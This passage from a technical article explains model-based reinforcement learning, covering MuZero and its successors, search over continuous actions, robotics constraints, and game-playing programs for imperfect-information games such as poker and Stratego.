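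In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero's random move choices and the noise added at the root of its search were not enough to reach the first reward. The failure was not simply a lack of playing time, because R2D2 scored about 2,000 points without a model or a search. Chess and Go avoid this problem because every game ends with a result, and in self-play a beginner plays against another beginner.

### Two hours of practice

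Even 200 million frames is about 925 hours of play. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. The human testers also had two hours to practise. MuZero reached only 22.7% of the human score in the median game, so the researchers made three changes and called the result EfficientZero.

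EfficientZero's most important change is to give the model a richer training signal. A reward is one number, and in many games it is usually zero, so EfficientZero also trains the dynamics network to predict a hidden state that matches the one the representation network computes from the next real screen. The comparison covers hundreds of numbers at every step and doesn't require predicting any pixels.

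EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of each reward separately, because the timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to predict on which frame the point will be lost.

The last change corrects value targets for old games, whose rewards depend on the weaker policy that played them. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards when a game is older, and estimates the rest of the target with a new search using the current network.

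| Program | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| EfficientZero without matching hidden states | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| EfficientZero without predicting total rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| EfficientZero without correcting old data | about 147% | about 84% |

EfficientZero beat the human testers in 14 of the 26 games. Its score of about 1,430% in Breakout contributes 55 of the 194 percentage points in its mean. It still scored only 97 in Private Eye, compared with 69,571 for the human testers, so the changes did not solve the problem of rare rewards. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to tasks with continuous actions.

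### When the exact rules still help

Schrittwieser and colleagues had so much computation that their results did not show how much extra is needed to learn the rules. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaZero and MuZero on one machine with four GPUs, training each program on 600,000 games with 200 simulations per move.

AlphaZero and MuZero were about equally strong in 9×9 Go, but AlphaZero was clearly stronger in 8×8 Othello. A move in Othello can flip discs all over the board, which probably makes the next position harder to predict than in Go, where most moves add one stone. With the Gumbel versions and only two simulations per move, MuZero was the weakest program in Go. The researchers suggest that such short searches gave it too little data to learn how the board changes. MuZero may have had a slight advantage in this comparison, because its dynamics network gave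 it additional layers.

On Atari, training with 50 simulations usually beat training with 2 or 18, but in Gravitar, a space game whose scenes change abruptly, 2 simulations worked much better. Wu and colleagues think the model's predictions match the real game less closely as the tree gets deeper, so a longer search produces worse estimates.

### Adding chance

MuZero's dynamics network always gives the same next state for the same current state and action, so it cannot represent chance events such as a dice roll. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a small game about meeting a bear to examine how this can mislead a search. Here is a version of that game with simple numbers.

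An agent can take a certain reward of 0.6 or enter a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns -1, and walking away earns 0. A trained agent hugs only teddy bears, so entering is worth 0.5 and the certain 0.6 is better. But MuZero's model has a single hidden state for having entered the forest, whichever bear is there. In the stored games, every hug earned 1, because the agent hugged only after seeing a teddy bear. The search can therefore value "enter, then hug" at 1 and choose the forest.

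MuZero did better on the bear game than this argument would lead us to expect. If teddy bears are rare, the policy network gives hugging a low prior, so the search runs few simulations on the misleading branch.

DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), removes the cause by splitting each step in two. The agent's action leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after a move but before the opponent rolls. A random outcome then leads to the next state. The search uses PUCT to choose actions and samples the random outcomes according to their predicted probabilities. In the forest, it would visit the teddy bear and the grizzly about equally often, find the best response to each, and value entering at 0.5.

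The program also has to learn what the random outcomes are. During training, an extra network compresses what happened next into one of a fixed list of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is from a given afterstate. In backgammon, it learned to use 21 codes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, it used one code and matched MuZero's strength.

Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program, while searching far fewer positions. In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where a random tile appears after each move, it averaged about 510,000 points, far more than MuZero. Its developers consider this result better than those of earlier programs that searched with the real rules, whereas *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) calls it comparable to those of other learning methods. In both games, branches for random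 outcomes leave fewer simulations for looking further ahead.

### What the learned model gets right

MuZero trains its model on games played by its own policy, but uses that model to search for a better policy. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how much of a problem this is in Breakout and in two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They ran the model along different sequences of actions and compared the predicted rewards with the real ones.

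MuZero's predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead but got worse further ahead, even for the actions it would normally choose. The errors were larger for sequences it would rarely choose. In the two control tasks, the model from early in training was also bad at evaluating the same agent's later, better policy. A search cannot find a better policy if the model gives that policy a poor score.

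He and colleagues compared search using the learned model with search using the real simulator. Without the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions alike, search with the learned model failed completely in Breakout and the landing task, and did much worse than search with the simulator on the pole task. With the prior restored, search with the learned model improved on the policy network in the two control tasks, though by much less than search with the simulator did, and it gave no improvement in Breakout. So the prior in MuZero also keeps the search among the actions for which the model is most accurate.

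This experiment understates how well the model works in normal use. He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts of up to 128 steps inside the model, but the model had been trained to predict only 5 or 10 steps ahead. MuZero normally runs the model for only a few steps before using the value network's estimate, so errors have less time to build up.

The model's errors can last longer when it underrates an unfamiliar move than when it overrates one. The search tends to play an overrated move, and the real result then corrects the model, but it avoids an underrated move, so the mistake can remain.

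In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed close to the real game over long sequences of moves. In Atari they drifted away after about five steps, the number used in training. The pictures are an imperfect guide to the hidden states, since in Breakout they did not show the ball, yet MuZero scored more than ten times as much as a human tester.

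Inaccurate states harmed the search less than one might expect. In Go, the value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over many positions cancelled much of the error. More simulations kept improving play in both board games, but in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### Learning a model without searching it

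DreamerV3 also learns a model from its own experience, but it uses the model to produce practice data and never builds a search tree. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

Its *world model* compresses each observation into a hidden state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Unlike MuZero's model, it also learns to reconstruct the observation, so it gets a detailed training signal from the first screen, even if the agent has not scored.

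DreamerV3 then starts from stored situations and lets its policy network act inside the world model for about 16 steps at a time. A value network estimates the rewards beyond that point. The program trains the policy network to choose actions more often if they turned out better than expected and less often if they turned out worse. When it acts in the real environment, it draws an action from the policy network with no lookahead.

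It also handles rare rewards differently. Training gives the policy a small fixed bonus for keeping its choices varied. The program scales large returns down to a standard range so that the bonus neither disappears nor dominates. It leaves small returns unchanged, so the bonus has more influence and the agent keeps trying different things until it finds a reward.

With one set of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including robot movement, Atari and three-dimensional mazes. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. The task rewards items collected on the way to a diamond, so it offers more guidance than Montezuma's Revenge. According to Scientific American (2025), DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, whereas an expert human needs 20 to 30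 minutes.

MuZero has the advantage in games that need exact calculation, such as chess and Go, where a single wrong move can lose the game and long searches greatly improve play. DreamerV3 was not tested on board games of this kind. It is the better choice for a new task with images, unusual rewards or continuous actions, because it works without retuning.

Search has also performed well with only two hours of Atari play. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110.4% for a world model without tree search, compared with EfficientZero's mean of 194.3%. However, the newer system covers all 26 games with a single model of about one gigabyte, while EfficientZero learns each game separately.

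### Recent work

An agent can score highly with an inaccurate model if its policy avoids situations where the model fails. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) therefore tests the model separately. The researchers freeze a trained agent's world model, train a new policy entirely inside it, and then try that policy in the real game. They ran this test on all 26 games of the two-hour benchmark. On one graphics card, the test took about 7 hours per game for DreamerV3 and more than 16 days for DIAMOND, another agent that learns inside a world model.

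Other researchers keep MuZero's search but change what it searches over. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) divides the hidden state into separate parts for each object. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) has each branch of the tree stand for a subgoal that may take many steps, so a short search can cover a long plan.

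An exact simulator is still valuable where one exists. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies games that continue while the program is searching. The program commits to its next few actions, uses the simulator to find the position they will lead to, and searches from that position. The paper uses AlphaZero's approach rather than MuZero's because an error in a learned model would make the program plan from a position that never occurs.

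## What happens when actions are continuous or too many to list?

AlphaZero's search rule, PUCT, needs a prior for every legal action and enough simulations to compare the promising ones. Go has 362 moves, so the network can output a prior for each. But a robot arm with seven joints has 11⁷ = 19,487,171 possible actions at every step, even if each joint gets only eleven settings from full speed backward to full speed forward.

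With equal priors and the 50 simulations per move that MuZero uses in Atari, the search would try about one action in 390,000 and never look a second step ahead. Even if a trained policy network narrowed each of the seven joints to three equally good settings, 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations would remain, about 44 times the number of simulations. Finer control, with 21 settings per joint, would give 1.8 billion actions.

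If the joints can take any value in a range, each exact action has probability zero. The network can only output a density, which is probability per unit of range. In *A0C*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018) point out that a density has no upper limit, so it could outweigh the average value in the PUCT score. The density also depends on the units. For a single joint, the same policy has a density about 57 times higher per radian than per degree.

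### Adding actions gradually

A0C, a version of AlphaZero for continuous actions, uses *progressive widening*. Each position in the tree starts with very few actions and gains more as simulations pass through it:

$$m(s) = c \cdot n(s)^{\kappa}$$

Here n(s) is the number of visits to position s, and m(s) is the number of actions the tree may hold for it. With A0C's settings, c = 1 and κ = 0.5, a position has 5 actions after 25 visits and 10 after 100. Promising positions get more visits and therefore more actions. The program draws each new action from the policy network, so the network influences which actions enter the tree instead of scaling an exploration bonus.

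Training the policy is also harder, because the search returns visit counts for only a few actions from a continuous range. A0C's network outputs a probability density over that range, and training raises the density at the most-visited samples relative to the others. Moerland and colleagues found that the density could narrow until all the samples were nearly identical, so they added a term that rewards spread.

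A0C was tested only on Pendulum, in which one motor swings a rod upright. It learned best with about 10 simulations per step. Larger trees allowed more search per decision but left time for fewer episodes and network updates. *Continuous Control for Searching and Planning with a Learned Model* (2020) added progressive widening to MuZero, and the resulting agent beat SAC, a widely used method without search, on tasks with few action dimensions.

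The seven-joint arm is much harder because fifty visits allow only seven actions, too few to try moving each joint in both directions. *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) adds that the widening rule ignores the rewards found so far, and that common schedules produce many short branches near the starting position. According to *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025), widening the actions is also not enough when the same action can lead to different results.

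### Searching a small sample

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws K actions from the policy network at each new position and searches only those. The rest of the search is almost unchanged, except that the prior needs a correction.

Suppose a motor accepts settings from 0 to 1. The policy spreads 80% of its probability evenly between 0 and 0.2, a density of 4, and the other 20% evenly above 0.2, a density of 0.25. Of ten samples, eight typically fall in the low range and two in the high range. If the search used the densities as priors, the low range would get a total of 8 × 4 = 32 and the high range 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The low range would hold 98% of the prior instead of 80%, because the policy would be used both to draw the samples and to weight them.

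Sampled MuZero removes the double count:

$$\text{corrected prior} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{share of the draws}}{\text{sampling probability}} \times \text{policy probability}$$

When the program samples from the policy itself, the two probabilities cancel and every draw gets the same prior, 1/K, which brings the low range back to 80%. If the program samples from a flattened version of the policy to get more variety, the correction restores the original preferences.

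Hubert and colleagues proved that, as K grows, the resulting visit counts approach those of a search over all actions, with a random error proportional to 1/√K. They then measured how small K can be.

| Task | Actions | Values of K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 362 | 15, 25, 50, 100 | 50 came close to searching all moves |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 18 | from 2 upward | 2 failed, 3 came close to searching all actions |
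| Running humanoid | 21 continuous dimensions | 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 3 was enough to learn well, no gain above 10 |

The Go and Ms. Pac-Man results come from one run per setting, and the humanoid results come from six. The Go programs used 400 simulations per move in training, and the control programs used 50.

Sampling just three actions in a 21-dimensional space probably works because a search only has to find an action better than the policy's average, and training carries that gain over to the next search.

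A long enough AlphaZero search eventually tries every move, but Sampled MuZero cannot visit an action it did not sample, however many simulations it runs. If the good actions hold 1% of the policy's probability, 20 samples include at least one of them only 18% of the time. Later searches in training draw new samples and may include a good action, but a robot that must act now has only the samples from its current search. Faster hardware helps only by allowing more samples.

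### Choosing an action in parts

Sampling still requires a policy network that can describe the actions. For their main control experiments, Hubert and colleagues split each dimension into seven settings and gave each dimension its own probabilities. The 21-dimensional humanoid then needs 147 outputs instead of 7²¹ (about 5.6 × 10¹⁷). The seven-joint arm would need 77.

A policy that assigns separate probabilities to each part of an action cannot represent that one part's setting should depend on another's. Suppose a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and either route requires two joints to be set for the same side. If the policy gives each joint a 50% chance of either side, half of its proposals are mismatched. The search can reject these, but the network cannot learn to stop proposing them unless it also stops proposing one of the routes.

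Choosing the joints' settings one at a time solves this, because the second choice can depend on the first. A tree would then need only eleven branches per level, but it would take seven levels to cover one movement of the arm and 21 to look three movements ahead. This makes the tree too deep instead of too wide, and the search has to evaluate the first joint's setting before the others are chosen.

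Sampled MuZero did well with separate probabilities. Learning from images, it equalled or beat Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, on all 20 tasks that both were tested on in the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies must balance, walk or run. It also controlled a humanoid with 56 action dimensions, beating earlier results with less than a tenth of the experience, though with only one run per task.

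### Sixteen actions, 32 simulations

Fifty simulations spread over 20 samples leave few for each, and the Gumbel search was designed for this situation. *EfficientZero V2* adapts that search to continuous actions. At the root it draws 16 actions, some from the policy and some from a flattened version of it, then uses sequential halving to choose among them in 32 simulations. Deeper in the tree, it draws fewer actions, and only from the policy, so the search can look further ahead.

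The published guarantee is only that the chosen action is at least as good as the policy's average, provided the values are correct and the sample is large. It does not bound how far the best of 16 sampled actions falls short of the best possible action.

The researchers also ran EfficientZero V2 with Sampled MuZero's search in place of its own. These are the scores on Control Suite tasks in which the program receives joint positions and speeds:

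| Task | EfficientZero V2's search, 32 simulations | Sampled MuZero's search, 50 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped walk | 926 | 255 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 825 | 357 |
| Walker run | 657 | 381 |
| Walker walk | 944 | 692 |
| Reacher, hard version | 795 | 755 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, rare rewards | 795 | 789 |

The new search was far better on four of the six tasks and slightly better on the other two. Part of the difference may come from the training target. In tasks with many action dimensions, EfficientZero V2 trains the policy on the single best action. Its researchers argue that, with so few samples in a large space, averaging over them pulls the policy toward mediocre actions. In Hex, however, Anthony and colleagues found that matching the full distribution of visits worked better.

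### Planning without a tree

Many control programs use no search. Their policy network outputs an average and a spread for each joint, the program draws one action, and training makes actions that turned out well more likely. Each step needs only one sample, so the size of the action space barely affects the amount of computation. Of two common methods, SAC was designed for continuous actions and PPO adapts to them easily.

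Others plan ahead without building a tree. The best known is the program that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) introduced in *TD-MPC2*. Like MuZero, it learns a model that predicts hidden states and rewards instead of images. At every step it plans as follows:

1. It draws 512 sequences of actions, each three steps long. Its policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random.
2. It runs each sequence through the learned model, adds up the predicted rewards, and adds a value estimate for the final state.
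3. It keeps the best 64 sequences and draws new ones around their weighted average.
4. After six rounds, it carries out the first action of a good sequence, then plans again from the new situation.

With one group of settings, TD-MPC2 beat SAC and DreamerV3 across 104 tasks with up to 39 action dimensions.

Its three-step horizon is short because longer action sequences are harder to search, a problem that better models would not remove. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which one action out of ten leads onward at each step and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect model and perfect values, a planner that tries 1,000 random three-step sequences finds a good one only 63% of the time. With ten-step sequences, the chance is about one in ten million.

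A tree search would solve this example easily because it checks the value after each step and would drop the dead ends immediately. But this works only because there are ten actions. If only one action in 19.5 million avoided a dead end, the search would fail at its first step.

*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) brings some of the tree's advantage to this kind of planner. It scores each sequence of actions by averaging the estimates from stopping after one step, two steps, and so on up to six, much as a tree search averages values from different depths. It also averages over four learned models, because a planner tends to find the actions that its model overrates. When Evers and colleagues ran the sequences chosen with a single model in the real simulator, the results were often worse than following the policy.

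### Which approach is ahead?

*EfficientZero V2* directly compares a tree search with TD-MPC2 on 20 Control Suite tasks, with three runs each. The programs trained on 50,000 to 100,000 decisions when learning from joint positions and speeds, and on twice as many when learning from images.

| Program | Lookahead when acting | Mean score, joint positions | Mean score, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 512 sequences, six rounds | 741 | not tested |
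| EfficientZero V2 | tree, 32 simulations | 723 | 726 |
| SAC | none | 552 | not tested |
| DreamerV3 | none | 517 | 499 |

In 2024, tree search performed about as well as the best planner and much better than DreamerV3. Chang and colleagues later ran a larger comparison, with one million steps and ten runs per task, but did not include tree search. In the table, a score of 1 on the Gym tasks matches TD3, an older method without search. The other columns show scores as a share of 1,000 points. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot.

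| Program | Plans ahead? | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning added | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

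MR.Q learns a model but does not plan with it. Adding TD-MPC2's planner made it worse on most tasks, although its model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Chang and colleagues trace this to the value estimates. With planning added, the training data contains the planner's actions, but the value targets still assume that the policy chooses the next action. The value network has had little training on the policy's own choices, so it tends to overrate them. Chang and colleagues' program, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and uses the lowest estimate, which removes most of the problem. Tree search can have this problem too, since overrated actions probably also misled the breadth-first search that Hamrick and colleagues tried in Sokoban.

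By 2026, short-horizon planners led these benchmarks. On the Control Suite, the best planner beat the best programs without planning by only 0.02. The planners had a clear advantage on the humanoid with hands, which has the most action dimensions. EfficientTDMPC, which extends BMPC, needed 57% fewer steps to reach BMPC's final average across the Control Suite and HumanoidBench. Evers and colleagues included MRS.Q, EfficientZero V2 and PPO among their baselines.

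Rankings on individual tasks are less reliable. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) reports that a new planner raised the score on a hard balancing task from 98 to 387, but with a spread of ±255 between runs.

Tree search is still used in this field. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) extends EfficientZero V2 to learning many humanoid tasks at once, and *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes Sampled MuZero's sampling as the popular way to handle continuous actions. Still, *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (2026) calls it challenging to build a good discrete set of actions for continuous control. Planners that sample action sequences have received more of the recent work, but no result here shows that tree search must perform worse.

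### What a physical robot adds

All these comparisons took place in simulation, where experience is easy to collect. At 50 decisions a second, EfficientZero V2's 100,000 decisions would take a real robot 33 minutes, and the million steps in the comparison by Chang and colleagues would take 5.6 hours. The 25 million frames that Sampled MuZero used would take almost six days. *EfficientZero V2* cites a controller that turned objects in a robot hand after about 100 million interactions, which would take 23 days of continuous running at the same rate.

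Practice would have to stop after each episode for a reset. A million steps in episodes of at most 1,000 steps means at least 1,000 resets, and on a real robot somebody has to stand the machine up again or put the cup back on the table. A learned model reduces the amount of practice needed, but resets are still necessary.

A robot also has to choose each action within one control period, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that the number of candidates and model calls limits what fits. TD-MPC2 predicts 512 × 3 × 6 = 9,216 states per decision, compared with 32 for EfficientZero V2, and needs about 770 times as much arithmetic. At 50 decisions a second, TD-MPC2 needs 1.8 trillion operations a second and EfficientZero V2 needs 2.4 billion. On a small on-board computer, this difference strongly favours tree search.

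The difference shrinks on a powerful graphics chip, because TD-MPC2 can process its 512 sequences together and makes only 18 model calls in a row. A tree search that runs its simulations one at a time makes 32, which leaves about 0.6 milliseconds for each call. Better chips and batching would relax this limit for both methods.

Delays, faulty sensors and hidden information are harder to engineer away. Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero on a benchmark that adds such problems to Control Suite tasks at three levels of difficulty:

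| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 861 | 517 | 245 |
| Walker | 960 | 449 | 71 |
| Quadruped | 987 | 946 | 348 |
| Humanoid | 289 | 109 | 1 |

Sampled MuZero had the best score on every easy and medium task. On the hard humanoid it scored about 1 point, as did the three methods without a tree, so tree search did not cause the failure. Sampled MuZero's model assumes that an action always has the same result, so it suits noisy tasks poorly.

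When robot experience is scarce, the usual approach is to train a policy in a simulator and then move it to the robot. A simulator can also save a state and return to it, which allows AlphaZero's kind of search without a learned model. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) uses such a search for tasks in which a robot has to move several objects. A learned policy proposes actions, the simulator computes their effects, and progressive widening adds more actions where the search looks promising. However, the simulator's friction, weights and delays never quite match the real ones, and a policy that learned to exploit a small mismatch may fail on the robot. Engineers often vary these quantities at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on one set of values.

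## Why do hidden information and extra players cause trouble?

AlphaZero's search depends on every position having a value of its own. Best play from a given chess position leads to the same result whatever the players would have done in other positions, so the search can stop there and use the network's estimate in place of the rest of the game. In games with hidden information, the value of a position also depends on what the players would have done in situations that never arose.

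### Positions without a fixed value

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes two points from the loser if either player chooses scissors, and one point otherwise. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Every choice then earns the opponent 0 points on average. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time.

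The game stays the same if the players choose in turn, as long as the second player can't see the first player's choice. The first player can then run a search that looks one move ahead. Under best play all three resulting positions are worth 0, so the search gives no reason to prefer the 40/40/20 mixture to any other. AlphaZero's search would return its prior. If the prior gave each move a probability of one third, an opponent who knew this could always play rock and win an average of a third of a point per game. The position after the first player chooses rock is worth 0 only if the first player chooses rock 40% of the time.

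A small poker game shows the same thing. Player 1 holds an ace or a queen, with equal probability, and player 2 always holds a king. Each puts one chip in the pot. Player 1 can check, and the higher card wins the pot, or bet another chip. After a bet, player 2 can fold and lose one chip, or call by adding a chip, and then the higher card wins. Player 1 should always bet with the ace, while betting with the queen is a bluff.

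| How often player 1 bluffs with the queen | Chance that a bet comes from a queen | Player 2's average result from calling |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | −2 |
| one time in three | 25% | −1 |
| always | 50% | 0 |

Player 2 always loses one chip by folding. With the same king and facing the same bet, player 2 should therefore fold against a player who never bluffs and call against one who always bluffs. The right choice depends on what player 1 would have done with a card that player 1 may not hold.

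The best bluffing rate is one in three, because player 2 then loses the same amount on average by calling or folding. Player 2 should call two times in three, so that a player with the queen loses the same amount on average by bluffing or checking. Neither player can now gain by changing strategy alone, a situation called a *Nash equilibrium*. When two players have exactly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy gives the best average result a player can guarantee against any opponent. In a balanced game, this means the player does not lose on average.

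A search that guesses the hidden cards and then treats them as face up would never bluff in this game, because an opponent who could see the queen would call and win two chips. Player 2 could notice this and fold to every bet, which would reduce player 1's average profit from a third of a chip per hand to zero.

### Self-play that goes in circles

Self-play without search can fail too. Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors begins by favouring rock. Training against itself moves it towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never gets any better. A program need not get stuck in this cycle in chess or Go, because there is always a best move and a player never needs to be unpredictable.

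The average of all the versions can still be good. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard method in poker programs, uses this. It plays against itself in rounds and adds up how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used. In the next round, it favours the actions with the largest totals. The strategy may keep changing from round to round, but the average approaches an equilibrium when two players have opposed interests.

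### Searching over beliefs

Brown and colleagues at Facebook AI Research combined CFR with AlphaZero's kind of learning in a program called ReBeL. Their idea can be illustrated with a game where each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version of this game, only a referee looks at the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each of the 52 possible cards, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the player's real card.

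Both players hear the plan and see the action, so both can work out how likely each card now is, and neither knows anything the other doesn't. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. This position is called a *public belief state*, and it does have a single value. In the tiny poker game, after player 1 bets, the position is worth −1 to player 2 if the chance of a queen is 25%, and 0 if the chance is 50%. The referee's game is equivalent to the original as long as each player knows the other's strategy, as game theory usually assumes.

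ReBeL's networks take beliefs as input. Its search solves the next part of the game with CFR and recalculates the values at the edge of that part in every iteration, because changing the strategy changes the beliefs there. The search results become training targets for the value network. In a game without hidden information, ReBeL works much like AlphaZero.

ReBeL does not know a real opponent's plan, so it has to use the one it calculated for them, which can go badly wrong. In the rock-paper-scissors game, a search might calculate that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time and paper 39.99%. The second player's best reply could then be to play paper every time, and an opponent who knew this would win two points a game with scissors. To avoid this, ReBeL stops its search at a random round and uses the strategies from that round. A single search may still return one fixed move, but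 over many games the mixture of moves comes close to the equilibrium.

ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a leading professional, and won by 165 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 69. Brown and colleagues limited it to nine actions per decision, using some knowledge of typical bet sizes. In a smaller form of poker, a value network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained by self-play, which directs training to beliefs that come up in play, did well.

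*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea with a search tree that, like AlphaZero's, grows unevenly towards the more relevant lines of play. This single algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a mostly invisible fugitive around London. In Scotland Yard, it used 400 simulations per move and won 55% of its games against the best earlier program, which used 10 million.

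Student of Games gave up some playing strength for its generality. In Go, it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, despite using 16,000 simulations per move to AlphaZero's 8,000. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than MCTS when no information is hidden. In poker, it beat Slumbot, a strong public program, by 7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 thousandths.

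### Stratego without search

Both programs list every hand or hidden situation a player could be in. This is manageable in poker, which has roughly a thousand possible pairs of cards. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. There are about 10⁶⁶ ways to arrange one side, too many for any program to list. Stratego games also last hundreds of moves, which DeepMind (2022) gave as the reason poker methods do not carry over.

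DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, does not search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues trained it from scratch by self-play and changed the learning rule to stop the cycling (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They illustrate the rule with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, but ordinary learning circles around this equilibrium.

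Perolat and colleagues' rule penalises each player for departing from a reference strategy. The penalty gives the game a single balance point, where learning settles. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In their example, both players start out showing heads 99.9% of the time. The table gives the rounded balance point they report for the first round and those the same calculation gives for the next three.

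| Round | Matching player shows heads | Other player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

A deep network only approximates this process, and it still gives terrible moves a small probability. The team therefore trained and filtered the policy to drop its least likely moves. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and ranked third there. It also won more than 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. It played at an expert level, but the best human players were still stronger.

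### Averaging over guesses

Other researchers have kept AlphaZero's tree and sampled the hidden information instead of listing every possibility. An earlier program, AlphaZe\*\*, guesses several complete positions, runs a separate search on each, and averages the resulting policies. This causes *strategy fusion*. Each search treats the hidden information as known, so it may choose a different move in each guessed position, but a real player cannot tell those positions apart and must use the same policy in all of them. In the tiny poker game, the searches would fold the king against an ace and call against a queen. With a 25% chance of a queen, averaging them would value player 2's position at −0.25, when the true value is −1.

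*MAPLE* (Li, Guei and colleagues, 2026) uses one search tree for all its guesses about the hidden position. For each move, the program picks five possible positions. Every simulation follows a single sequence of moves through all five, drops any position in which those moves are illegal, and averages the network's policies and values for the rest. The amount of computation stays predictable, at five network evaluations per simulation.

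The quality of the guesses also matters. A program that guessed ace and queen equally often after a bet would value calling at 0 and always call, so player 1 would stop bluffing and earn half a chip per hand instead of a third. To improve its guesses, MAPLE draws 50 candidate positions and uses an extra network, trained during self-play, to pick the five that best fit the player's observations.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 9×9 Phantom Go and 11×11 Dark Hex, in which players cannot see their opponent's stones.

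| Program | Phantom Go, Elo | Dark Hex, Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZe\*\* | 1,063 | 1,130 |
| MAPLE with random guesses | 1,209 | 1,076 |
| MAPLE | 1,354 | 1,266 |

The single tree helped in Phantom Go even with random guesses, but in Dark Hex, which has a larger board and more possible hidden positions, it helped only with good guesses. These ratings come from games against saved versions of the same three programs, so they show that MAPLE improves on AlphaZe\*\* but not how close it comes to an equilibrium. Unlike ReBeL, MAPLE is not guaranteed to approach one.

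### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) introduced Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. *Nature* published the work in September 2026. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), one of the researchers describes the difficulty of hidden information: "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it".

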